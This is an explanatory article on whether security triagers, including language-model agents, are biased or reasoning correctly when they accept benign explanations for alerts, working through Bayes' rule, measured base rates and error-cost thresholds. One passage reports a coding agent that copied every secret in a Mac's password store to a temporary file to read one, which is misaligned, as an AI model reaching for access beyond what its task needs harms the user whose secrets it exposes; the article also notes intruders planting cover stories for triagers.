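# Whether Accepting Benign Explanations in Security Alert Triage Is a Bias or Correct Base-Rate Reasoning

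## Alert triage, benign explanations and the probability of intrusion

Alert triage is the first step in handling a security alert, when a person or program decides whether it deserves a closer look. Organisations with large computer networks record activity such as logins, program starts and network connections. Detection software compares these records with rules or a learned picture of normal activity, and raises an alert when it finds something that may be hostile. Most alerts come from ordinary work, so a triager who assumes that an alert is harmless will usually be right. But intruders know this and try to make their activity look like ordinary work. This has led to a dispute over whether triagers that readily accept innocent explanations, particularly language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), are biased or are reasoning correctly from the fact that intrusions are rare.

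### Dismissing and escalating

The team that handles alerts is the security operations centre. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, describe centres that process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises. Most of that volume stops at the first tier, where the triager either dismisses the alert, which closes it without further review, or escalates it to a more senior analyst. Two mistakes are possible. A miss is an intrusion alert that the triager dismissed, and a false alarm is a benign alert that the triager escalated. (Writers on detection software often use "false alarm" more widely, for any benign alert at all.)

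Many benign alerts come from rules that work as intended. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign triggers" for cases where the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that network. Microsoft's monitoring product, Sentinel, includes this distinction in the reasons an analyst must choose from when closing an incident, listing "suspicious but expected" separately from faulty rule logic. An answer on Microsoft Q&A gives the example of someone who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. A better-written rule can remove alerts caused by faulty logic, but it cannot easily remove this kind, because an intruder would raise access rights in the same way and the team wants to know when that happens.

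Software companies already sell language models that make the triage decision. Microsoft documents an agent for its Defender product that judges each supported alert as it arrives, resolving those it finds harmless and leaving the incident open for an analyst when it finds an alert malicious. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a similar agent, which attaches a confidence level to its verdict and ends the investigation early when it classes an alert as low risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, by Google's count, this agent had processed more than 5 million alerts in a year. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) presents an experimental version that closes an alert when its verdict is "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more.

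In all of these designs, analysts review mistaken escalations but normally not mistaken dismissals. An analyst who receives a harmless alert spends some time finding its cause, such as a maintenance job, and closes it. When the triager dismisses an intrusion alert, the intruder carries on, though the same intrusion may raise other alerts that reach an analyst. For this reason, Canale counts attack alerts that the model closed separately from attacks that have no alert left in the analysts' queue. Analysts can also return to a closed alert, but they need a reason to do so. Because analysts discover false alarms in their normal work but may discover a miss months later or never, a triager that dismisses too much can appear to make very few mistakes.

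### Why intrusions resemble administration

Administrative work sets off so many rules because administrators routinely do what intruders want to do once inside: run commands on other machines, change access rights and copy data in bulk. For example, administrators use PsExec, a Microsoft tool, to run commands on remote Windows computers. Elastic's *PsExec Network Connection*, a published detection rule that fires when the tool connects to the network, includes a note that PsExec is "a dual-use tool" and that each organisation should work out how much noise to expect from it. Intruders like such tools because they are already installed and trusted, and because using them avoids the work of writing malware, a practice known as living off the land. In *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies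 report that their testers often find overly broad exceptions for PsExec, which organisations grant because administrators use it regularly, and that intruders exploit these gaps to move between machines unnoticed. Intruders also use masquerading, which means giving a file, task or service a name or location that makes it look legitimate. MITRE ATT&CK's *Masquerading* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, lists dozens of cases, including malicious installers that the Sandworm group disguised as Windows update packages. The NotPetya malware combined both practices by carrying a copy of PsExec under the filename dllhost.dat.

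A benign explanation is an innocent account of the activity behind an alert, such as maintenance by an administrator, and it is very often true. Canale filled a simulated network with legitimate activity that resembles attacks, including nightly backups, software launches, engineers' routine sessions and incident response. A cover story is a benign explanation that an intruder plants for the defender to find, for instance in a log field the intruder controls, and on the screen it can look identical to a true one.

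### Bayes' rule and the 10,000 alerts

Judging how much an innocent explanation should reassure a triager starts with the base rate, the share of cases in a stated class that are intrusions. The class has to be stated because the share may be very different among all alerts in a network than among alerts from one rule. A triager who knows only that an alert belongs to the class can use its base rate as the prior, the probability of intrusion before considering the evidence of the case. The posterior is the probability after considering that evidence.

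A triager updates the probability of intrusion using the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under intrusion than under innocent activity. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of intrusion, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is equally likely in both cases and should not change the probability, however innocent or sinister it sounds.

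The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds of intrusion are the probability of intrusion divided by the probability that the activity is benign, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Writing I for intrusion, B for benign activity and E for the evidence, and P(I | E) for the probability of I given E, Bayes' rule reads:

P(I | E) / P(B | E) = [P(I) / P(B)] × [P(E | I) / P(E | B)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

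The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), by which P(I | E) = P(I and E) / P(E) and P(B | E) = P(B and E) / P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and leaves P(I and E) / P(B and E) on the right. Each of these probabilities is a prior multiplied by a likelihood, so the ratio equals [P(I) × P(E | I)] / [P(B) × P(E | B)], which gives the rule.

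Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule fires 10,000 times in a quarter and 10 of the alerts are intrusions, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the same benign explanation appears in 90% of the benign alerts and 10% of the intrusions. The explanation is that the account belongs to a known administrator, the activity took place in working hours, and the job has a ticket number. Then 8,991 of the 9,990 benign alerts come with the explanation, and so does one of the 10 intrusions.

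| | With the explanation | Without it | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Benign alerts | 8,991 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Total | 8,992 | 1,008 | 10,000 |
| Share that are intrusions | 0.011% | 0.89% | 0.1% |

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. The prior odds of intrusion are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. When the explanation is present, the likelihood ratio is 10% over 90%, or 1/9, so the posterior odds are 1 to 8,991, or one intrusion among 8,992 explained alerts. When it is absent, the likelihood ratio is 90% over 10%, or 9, so the posterior odds rise to 9 to 999, or nine intrusions among 1,008 unexplained alerts.

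Most of the reassurance in the left-hand column does not come from the explanation. Before anyone had read the account name or the ticket number, the alert was already 99.9% likely to be benign, and reading them moves that figure to 99.989%. A model that closes the alert "because there is a ticket" reaches the probable conclusion, but the ticket has done much less of the work than the model's wording suggests. (Looked at from the side of risk, the explanation does matter, as it cuts the remaining chance of intrusion to about a ninth.)

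An alert without the explanation has a 0.89% probability of being an intrusion, P(I | E), even though 90% of intrusions lack the explanation, P(E | I). People tend to confuse these two probabilities. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson uses the name base-rate fallacy for the general failure to take the rate of incidence into account, and admits that such results often surprise him as well. In a drug-testing example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches*, 3% of a population use heroin, and a test detects 95% of users while wrongly flagging 10% of non-users. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, close to the 9 of a missing explanation, but it raises the probability of heroin use to 22.7%. The probability of intrusion for an unexplained alert stays below 1% because its prior is thirty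 times lower.

The ratio of 1/9 applies to the explanation as a whole, with account, hours and ticket taken together. Someone who gave each of the three its own ratio of 1/9 and multiplied them would get 1/729, and would put the chance of intrusion at about one in 728,000. Multiplying is valid only if the three items are independent of each other, both among intrusions and among benign alerts, and they are unlikely to be. An intruder who steals an administrator's account and uses it while its owner is at work meets two of the three conditions at once, so a long list of innocent details can be weaker evidence than its length suggests.

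### Two meanings of "bias"

People who call a triager biased may be objecting to its probabilities or to its decisions. Its probabilities are biased if they are systematically higher or lower than the posterior that the evidence supports. If 0.011% of explained alerts are intrusions and the triager estimates 0.001%, it is biased towards the benign reading by a factor of about ten. If it estimates 5%, it is biased towards intrusion. Its decisions are biased if it tends to dismiss alerts more often than it escalates them, or to make one kind of error more often than the other.

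McKay and Efferson (2010) made this distinction in *The Subtleties of Error Management* because they thought researchers in evolutionary psychology too often took lopsided behaviour as proof of distorted belief. Their example is George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose that 2% of women would welcome an approach from him, that he knows this exactly, and that a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that a 1% chance of success makes an approach worthwhile. He will approach every woman and be slapped 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate.

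Suppose a triager handles the 10,000 alerts by dismissing every explained alert and escalating every unexplained one. It dismisses almost 90% of them, so a critic could fairly say it leans towards dismissal. But its errors are 999 false alarms and one miss, so judged by its errors it leans heavily towards escalation. McKay and Efferson noticed that behaviour can lean in opposite directions on these two measures, and both descriptions can be true of a triager whose probabilities are exactly right.

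Triagers that estimate different probabilities of intrusion can also make the same decisions. One that puts the probability at 0.001% and one that correctly puts it at 0.011% may both dismiss all 8,992 explained alerts. A high dismissal rate is therefore poor evidence of bias in the sense of a wrong probability, and so is a single miss. A model that closes the one explained alert that was an intrusion has made a serious mistake, but a correct probability of 0.011% predicts one such mistake per quarter.

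### What the dispute is about

The argument over benign explanations runs together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

One question is how probable an intrusion is, given the alert and its benign explanation. The answer depends on how many alerts of that class were intrusions, and how often the explanation appeared among intrusions and among benign alerts. Better records could in principle settle disagreements about this, but they are hard to get because missed intrusions go unrecorded.

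Whether to dismiss an alert depends on costs as well as the probability of intrusion. A probability of 0.011% justifies dismissal only if it is below the closing threshold, the probability below which dismissing costs less than escalating. The operator of a power grid and the owner of a test server could agree on every figure in the table and still reasonably treat the same alert differently. Someone who says that the model "should have checked" is often making a claim about costs, and showing that the model's probability was accurate does not answer it.

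Intruders can change one of the two percentages in the example. The 90% comes from administrators going about their work, which they do the same way however a triager reads their ticket numbers. The 10% comes from intruders, who can raise it by arranging to have a ticket number too. A medical test differs because a disease can't learn how the test works and adjust to it. Axelsson mentions advice to intruders, in print by 1948, that anyone trying to get past an ordinary electronic alarm should do it while the building is in normal use, because by then the guards are used to false alarms.

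## How rare intrusions are among alerts, and which base rate applies

The best argument for accepting benign explanations of alerts is a base-rate calculation. Axelsson (1999) worked it through for a small hypothetical computer installation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and he used the same figures in his 2000 journal article.

### Axelsson's calculation

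The installation has a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries for single actions. Axelsson assumed two intrusion attempts a day. From an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs, he estimated that each attempt affects ten records. That makes 20 intrusion records in a million, a base rate of 0.00002.

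A detector reads these records and raises alerts. Writing A for an alert, and I and B for intrusion and benign activity as before, the share of alerts that are correct is:

P(I | A) = 0.00002 × P(A | I) / [0.00002 × P(A | I) + 0.99998 × P(A | B)]

P(A | I) is the detection rate. Axelsson calls P(A | B) the false-alarm rate, counting any benign alert as a false alarm.

If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 benign record in 100,000, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0.00002 and the denominator is about 0.00003, so only two alerts in three are correct. Counting gives the same answer. Axelsson groups the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of which are intrusions. The detector raises two correct alerts and, on average, one wrong one. An alert from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, but the prior odds of an intrusion are about 1 to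 50,000, so the posterior odds are only 2 to 1.

If the detector catches 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alerts are correct. The false-alarm rate affects that share much more. If the detector catches every intrusion but flags 1 benign event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alerts a day alongside two correct ones, and the correct share falls to about 2%. Axelsson doubted that even rule-based detectors could reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions.

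The share of a detector's alerts that are correct is also the base rate for the person triaging them. In this example, someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time, even though the detector raises no alert on 99.9% of benign events.

In 1999, Axelsson worried that if only a small share of alerts were correct, the security officer would learn to "safely ignore all alarms". His 2000 article changes "safely" to "(un)safely". Both versions make sense, because dismissing any one of the 102 alerts is very probably right, but dismissing all 102 lets both intruders through.

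His inputs were assumptions, and he said so in 1999, when he called the probabilities subjective and asked for future work to measure them.

### Measured rates

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, a research centre with more than 17,000 users. The researchers had 115.6 million alerts from Zeek, the centre's network monitoring program. They sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. They matched alerts to successful intrusions using the network addresses and dates in the centre's forensic reports. They identified failed attempts from the log of an automatic blocking system, after removing the harmless activity it had also blocked. Two of the centre's analysts helped them identify benign triggers, and they counted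 only cases with clear evidence.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful intrusion | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

About one alert in 13,000 belonged to a known successful intrusion. This strongly supports the innocent reading, but the rate is less reliable than one would expect from millions of alerts, because the 1,114 intrusion alerts came from only three intrusions. One intruder got in through a database account that had no password, then used the machine to scan other networks and guess passwords, which raised 1,101 alerts in under four hours. The other two intrusions raised 13 between them. Without those 1,101 alerts, the rate would have been about one in a million.

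The total is also debatable. About 2.6 million of the benign triggers were notices that logging had failed, which few people would mistake for attacks, and another 2.7 million came from outside firms testing the network's defences. The blocking system also dealt with 45% of the alerts before an analyst had to. Of the roughly 8 million alerts that remained, up to one in 7,000 was part of a successful intrusion.

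The definition of an intrusion affects the base rate most. Yang and colleagues used "true attacks" only for attacks that compromised a system or did damage, while Axelsson counted attempts. Counting attempts at the Illinois centre as well raises the share from 0.01% to 27%.

Analysts' impressions fall between these figures. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven operations centres. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst's description of the team's alarms. The researchers concluded that it referred mostly to benign triggers, such as a rule correctly reporting an outdated version of Java that the machine's owner has decided to keep. One survey respondent put real threats at 1 in every 100 alerts investigated, and another at 50 in 200. Nobody checked these estimates, and respondents may have disagreed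 about whether a failed attack is a real threat.

The newest figures come from Intezer, a company that sells automated triage, and rest on its own verdicts about its own customers' alerts. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed 16.9 million alerts and found about 73,000 connected with AI tools. Many came from coding agents, which let a language model run commands on a developer's computer. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. The real attacks were all fraudulent emails that used the names of AI products as bait, so Intezer found no intrusions among the alerts that companies' own agents raised. Some alerts were obviously false. For example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off a rule called "Ransomware Operations detected".

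The 5.8% is harder to classify. It includes alerts about agents that developers had started with permission prompts turned off, and about an agent that copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file in order to read one of them. No intruder was involved, so these alerts count as benign for the base rate, but a company might still want an analyst to see them.

Intezer's figures imply a much higher rate for alerts of all kinds. An average organisation receives 450,000 alerts a year, according to a report in The Hacker News (2026) on 25 million alerts that the company triaged. About 54 real threats a year begin with alerts marked low-severity or informational, and these are nearly 1% of confirmed incidents. That would make about 5,400 incidents a year, or 1.2% of alerts, more than a hundred times the rate at the Illinois centre. Intezer's data include phishing emails and malware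 on individual machines, which the Illinois study did not cover.

### One alert, many classes

Every alert belongs to many classes, and Bayes' rule does not specify which class's share of intrusions to use as the prior. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It arises in Axelsson's example, where intrusions make up 1 in 50,000 records but 2 in 3 of his best detector's alerts.

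PowerShell, a scripting tool that Microsoft installs with Windows and that administrators use every day, had a far higher malicious share in a malware sandbox than on ordinary computers. Symantec's *The Increased Use of PowerShell in Attacks* found that 95.4% of the 49,127 PowerShell scripts that reached the company's sandbox, an isolated system for examining suspect files, in 2016 were malicious. Symantec's *PowerShell Threats Grow Further and Operate in Plain Sight* put the malicious share of PowerShell use on ordinary computers at 0.8% in 2018, and its *Internet Security Threat Report* (2019) also put it below 1%.

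The two years between the samples explain little of the difference in their rates. Scripts generally reach a sandbox because a person or program already found them suspicious, so 95.4% is the base rate for scripts that have failed an earlier check. The base rate for alerts is probably in between, because detection rules pick alerts out from ordinary activity, but many rules are less selective than an analyst who decides to send a file for examination.

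Suppose an innocent explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 both for a script in the sandbox and for one on an office computer. It lowers the probability of malice from 95.4% to about 70% for the sandbox script, and from 0.8% to 0.09% for the office script. A triager who accepted the explanation in both cases would probably be wrong about the sandbox script and almost certainly right about the office script.

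TechRadar's *Cybercriminals love this little-known Microsoft tool a lot* describes a widely reported statistic from the security company Bitdefender, which analyzed 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of high-severity attacks used legitimate system tools. This is the probability of seeing such a tool given a serious attack. It doesn't measure how often the use of such a tool is an attack, though it is easy to mistake for that base rate. Bitdefender also found PowerShell on 73% of computers, so its presence alone can't be very informative.

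The share of alerts that come from real attacks varies as much between rules as between tools. Tsegai and colleagues test triage on alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, and 225 of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, or 18%, belong to the attack. Two rules for web-server errors produced 220 alerts, all from the attack, while a rule for successful mail-server logins produced 433, none from the attack. Applying the 18% rate to these rules would greatly underestimate the chance of an attack for the web-server alerts and overestimate it for the login alerts. Even a single rule can have different rates in different organisations. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells an item called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Each sale sets off a rule against database attacks, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data.

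Differences between machines can be even larger. At the Illinois centre, the average machine had 0.14 alerts in a four-hour window, while the machine with the unprotected database account had 1,100, all from the intrusion. The base rate for that machine that morning was nearly 100%, compared with 0.01% for the whole network. Yang and colleagues suggest prioritising machines with rare combinations of alerts because all three intrusions in the period stood out this way, but three cases are too few to show how well this would work.

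Narrow classes match an alert more closely but contain few past cases, which makes their intrusion rates uncertain. If a rule has fired n times without an intrusion, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, the chance of seeing no intrusion in n independent alerts is (1 − 3/n)^n, or roughly 5%. For the 433 harmless mail logins, 3/n is 0.7%. To show with the same confidence that a class has a rate below 0.011%, the figure for explained alerts in the earlier example, a team would need about 27,000 alerts without an intrusion. It would need more if the alerts came in bursts, as those at Illinois did, because a hundred alerts from one episode are closer to one observation than to a hundred. An intruder who knows which classes a triager trusts can also try to make their activity fit one of them.

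The same problem affects a model that attaches a probability to its verdict. *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (The Hacker News, 2026), which draws on Intezer's data, points out that such a probability applies to inputs similar to the one being judged. If the model was given only the alert's title and severity, a 90% probability may be accurate across alerts that share them, but it doesn't account for what is happening on the machine.

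Alert classes also change over time. Fishbein notes that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to mean that an intruder had probably taken over the computer. Coding agents now produce such activity for harmless reasons, and the number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. A team using a base rate from before its developers had agents would overestimate how likely these alerts are to be intrusions. A rate measured now will become too low if intruders begin to take over the agents.

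### When a base rate deserves weight

Psychologists had a related argument in the 1990s over experiments in which people seemed to neglect base rates. In the most famous one, participants judged from a short description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer, knowing that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that researchers had oversold the fallacy. He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates, but that how much depends on the task. In particular, people give base rates more weight when they have learned them implicitly.

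Koehler also argued that few tasks fit the simple Bayesian framework unambiguously. In a laboratory the experimenter stipulates that there are 30 engineers, but in most real decisions somebody has to work out which rate is relevant and then find its value. A person who gives little weight to an announced rate may therefore have a good reason.

An analyst who has closed the same alert 400 times has learned its base rate from experience, and relying heavily on that rate is not a fallacy. A stated figure such as "99% of alerts are false positives" deserves much less weight unless someone measured it on similar alerts. A language model new to a network has no such history to rely on unless its operator supplies one.

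In *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), one of the replies published alongside Koehler's article, Cynthia Thomsen and Eugene Borgida found his critique persuasive but overstated, and they wanted to keep the Bayesian standard. There is a good case for keeping it in triage, because Koehler's argument doesn't change the arithmetic once the rate and the class are known. If 0.1% of the alerts in the right class are intrusions, a benign explanation is correct 999 times in 1,000.

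In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), Isaac Levi thought that Koehler had paid too little attention to the difference between a base rate that one may adopt as one's probability and one that one must adopt. He added that which kind applies depends on how precise the rate is and what one knows about the reference class, and that a person's probability may have no single value. This seems right for many alerts. A triager might know that 0.1% of a rule's alerts across a whole company are intrusions, but know almost nothing about the server in question. The triager can then reasonably hold a range, perhaps from 0.01% to 3%, and the important question is whether every value in the range leads to the same decision.

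Terry Connolly's reply, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), questioned whether information in real settings divides neatly into base rates and facts about the individual case. The information in an alert often doesn't. For example, the fact that an account belongs to an administrator can define a narrower class with its own base rate, or it can be treated as evidence with a likelihood ratio. Both treatments give the same posterior if the triager uses the fact only once.

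It is easy to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, 0.011% of explained alerts were intrusions, and that figure already allows for the account, the working hours and the ticket number. A triager who starts from that rate, reads the ticket and applies the ratio of 1/9 again gets 0.0012%, which is nine times too low. This bias towards the benign reading comes from giving a base rate too much weight, the opposite of the error Axelsson warned about.

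### Missed intrusions in the records

A team that measures its own base rate can count only the intrusions someone recognised, and any intrusion among the dismissed alerts is recorded as benign. If analysts recognise every intrusion that reaches them and the missed ones are never discovered later, the recorded base rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall, the share of intrusion alerts that reach an analyst.

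If a hurried triager dismissed 5 of the 10 intrusions in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the records would contain only the other 5, a rate of 0.05% when the true rate is 0.1%.

In the next quarter, a careful triager takes over, uses the recorded rate as the prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose the triager closes any alert with less than a 0.5% probability of being an intrusion. With the true base rate, an alert without a benign explanation has a 0.89% probability, so it should go to an analyst. With the recorded rate, the prior odds are 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 9 to 1,999, a probability of 0.45%. The triager therefore dismisses the unexplained alerts along with the explained ones and misses all ten of the quarter's intrusions. The records for that quarter contain no intrusions, which seems to justify dismissing every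 alert in the following quarter.

Dismissals can also distort the likelihood ratio, even when they barely change the recorded base rate. Suppose instead that the triager dismisses every explained alert, escalates every unexplained one and so misses a single intrusion. The recorded base rate is 0.09%, which is nearly right. But all nine recorded intrusions lack the explanation, so its recorded frequency among intrusions is 0% instead of the true 10%, and its likelihood ratio falls from 1/9 to zero. Someone reading these records would conclude that no alert with a ticket number has ever been an intrusion, and would have no reason to doubt that such alerts should be dismissed.

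The practical effect of this is hard to measure, because the cases that would show it are missing from the records. The Hacker News reports that about 60% of alerts go unreviewed. It also reports that Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found about 2,600 active infections, a rate of 3.2%. In 51% of the infected cases, the machine's security software had already reported the threat as mitigated. An organisation that believed those reports would count about 1,270 active infections instead of 2,600, so its recorded rate would be about half the true one, as in the example. Intezer sells this kind of investigation, so it has an interest in the result, but a memory scan at least doesn't depend on the original verdict.

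The Illinois figures could contain the same error, because Yang and colleagues say that their 3.4 million unknown alerts could include attacks that the centre missed. If one in 1,000 of those alerts belonged to a successful intrusion, the share of all alerts that do would rise from about 0.008% to 0.03%.

A team that knew its recall could correct the recorded rate by dividing it by recall, so a recall of 10% would multiply the rate by ten. Estimating recall requires information from outside the escalated alerts. At the Illinois centre, the network alerts missed four of the eleven successful intrusions between 2018 and 2022, which account owners, administrators and other tools found instead. Such reports help, but they arrive by chance, so a team that wants to estimate its recall has to examine a random sample of the alerts it dismissed.

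## How the costs of errors set the point at which an alert should be closed

The usual way to combine the probability of intrusion with the costs of the two mistakes is to compare the expected cost of each action. An action's expected cost is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability.

### The closing threshold

Let p be the probability of intrusion, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Dismissing the alert costs M if it was an intrusion, so its expected cost is p × M. Escalating it costs F if it was benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Dismissing is cheaper when

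p × M < (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (M + F) < F, and so

p < F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the closing threshold. Elkan (2001) derives it for any decision between two classes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) apply it to security alerts in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%.

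Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, a false alarm costs $50 of an analyst's time and a miss costs $100,000. The triager should escalate an alert if its probability of being an intrusion is above 50/100,050, or 0.05%. An explained alert has a 0.011% probability, so the triager should close it, because dismissing it has an expected cost of $11 and escalating it costs $50. An unexplained alert has a 0.89% probability, so the triager should escalate it, because dismissing it has an expected cost of $893.

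| Policy for the 10,000 alerts | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss everything | 10 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 9,990 | $499,500 |
| Dismiss explained alerts, escalate the rest | 1 | 999 | $149,950 |

More than 99% of the alerts in each group are benign, so a triager who follows the threshold escalates 1,008 alerts while correctly believing that each is almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The cost of a miss is a reason to escalate the unexplained alert, but it doesn't change the probability of intrusion, which is 0.89%.

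A triager could reach the same action by overstating the probability, but the cost of a miss may then be counted twice. This happens if a model raises its estimate for an explained alert to 5% because a miss would be terrible, and the operator's software then compares the 5% with a closing threshold that already reflects that cost. Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities from the unadjusted data and using the costs only when making the decision.

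Elkan also points out that classifiers trained for accuracy implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Such a classifier would dismiss all 10,000 alerts and be right 99.9% of the time, but its misses would cost $1,000,000. Canale's triager closes an alert at a confidence of 0.7. If that confidence were an accurate probability, closing the alert would make sense only if a miss cost no more than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm.

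Unequal costs also change which alerts are hard to decide. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold, but they define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%. Every such alert is far above the 9.1% threshold, so the rule never has any effect. The alerts that are hard to decide are those near the threshold, and with a threshold of 0.05%, those look almost certainly benign.

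### Judging detectors and triagers by expected cost

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used expected cost to compare and tune detectors. They measure costs in units of one false alarm, so C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. For a detector with miss rate β and false-alarm rate α, and a base rate of p, the expected cost per network session is:

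min{Cβp, (1 − α)(1 − p)} + min{C(1 − β)p, α(1 − p)}

The first term covers sessions without an alarm and the second covers sessions with one. In each case the administrator either ignores the session or responds as if it were an intrusion, whichever costs less. The best response to an alarm is therefore sometimes to ignore it.

Their worked example uses an evaluation that simulated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, and sets C at 500. The better of their two detectors, at its best setting, catches 72% of attempts and flags 15 in every 100,000 benign sessions. By Bayes' rule, only about a quarter of its alarms are correct, but the administrator should respond to all of them because that is well above the threshold of 1/501, or 0.2%. If fewer than about one session in 15 million were an intrusion, the administrator should ignore every alarm. If more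 than 0.7% were, treating every session as an intrusion would have a lower expected cost.

The same method gives the range of cost ratios over which a signal is worth following:

[(1 − p)/p] × [α/(1 − β)] < C < [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − α)/β]

A benign explanation is missing for 90% of intrusions and 10% of benign alerts. With a base rate of 0.1%, closing the explained alerts and escalating the rest is the cheapest of the three policies when C, the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, is between 111 and 8,991. At $50 per false alarm, that corresponds to a miss cost between about $5,600 and $450,000, so the $100,000 figure could be several times too low or many times too high without changing any decision. But dismissing all 10,000 alerts would be cheapest for the owner of a test server who would lose only $5,000 from a missed intrusion, and escalating all of them would be cheapest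 for a power company that would lose $1 million.

This tolerance is useful because the costs are hard to estimate. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) estimates about $80 for an average alert, assuming ten minutes of first-tier work at $70 an hour and a further two-hour investigation for half of alerts. That would raise the threshold to 0.08%, which changes nothing in the example. The cost of a miss is more uncertain, and Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share their figures.

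Tests of language models tend to express the costs less directly. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents. It caught 97.1% of the 475 attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the 319 benign cases. They combined the two rates in an F-measure, a kind of weighted average, that gives recall nine times the weight. Writing R for recall and D for the share of benign cases correctly dismissed:

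1 / score = 0.9 / R + 0.1 / D

The agent scored 0.94, compared with about 0.86 for their estimate of human analysts.

Begimher and colleagues give a second reason for the weighting, besides the greater harm of a miss. They argue that a model that dismisses a real attack has probably reasoned superficially or hallucinated, while one that escalates a benign alert has usually just been cautious. This may be a good reason to weight a test of a model's ability that way, but it doesn't help an operator decide which alerts to close. Even a triager with perfectly accurate probabilities would sometimes dismiss an attack.

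The formula uses rates, so the cost ratio implied by its weight of nine depends on the mix of cases. At the agent's results, one more missed attack lowers the score about as much as 3.5 more false alarms. Among the 10,000 alerts, where benign alerts outnumber intrusions by 999 to 1, the same weighting would make one missed intrusion count as much as about 5,000 false alarms.

This can rank triagers in the wrong order. If the agent kept its error rates on the 10,000 alerts, it would miss 0.3 intrusions on average and raise about 2,660 false alarms, at an expected cost of about $163,000. The rule of closing explained alerts and escalating the rest catches 90% of intrusions and dismisses 90% of benign alerts. It scores lower, at 0.90, but its expected cost is also lower, at about $150,000.

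### How much a miss really costs

People who want triagers to escalate more alerts argue that a miss could be catastrophic. If they mean that no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss, the threshold is zero and triagers should escalate everything, which is the same as having no triage. They therefore need to estimate the cost of a miss. There are reasons to think that the effective cost is often lower than the damage from a full intrusion, and that a false alarm costs more than the analyst's wages.

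One reason is that analysts have limited time. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems Under a Resource Constraint* (Ryu and Rhee, 2008) criticised existing models for assuming that security staff respond to every alarm without delay. Suppose the analysts in the example can review 1,000 alerts a quarter. If the triager escalates only the 1,008 unexplained alerts, they can review nearly all of them and reach about nine of the ten intrusions. If it escalates all 10,000 and they pick at random, they reach one on average. Time spent on explained alerts leaves less for unexplained ones, and reviewing an unexplained alert avoids $893 of expected losses, compared with $11 for an explained one.

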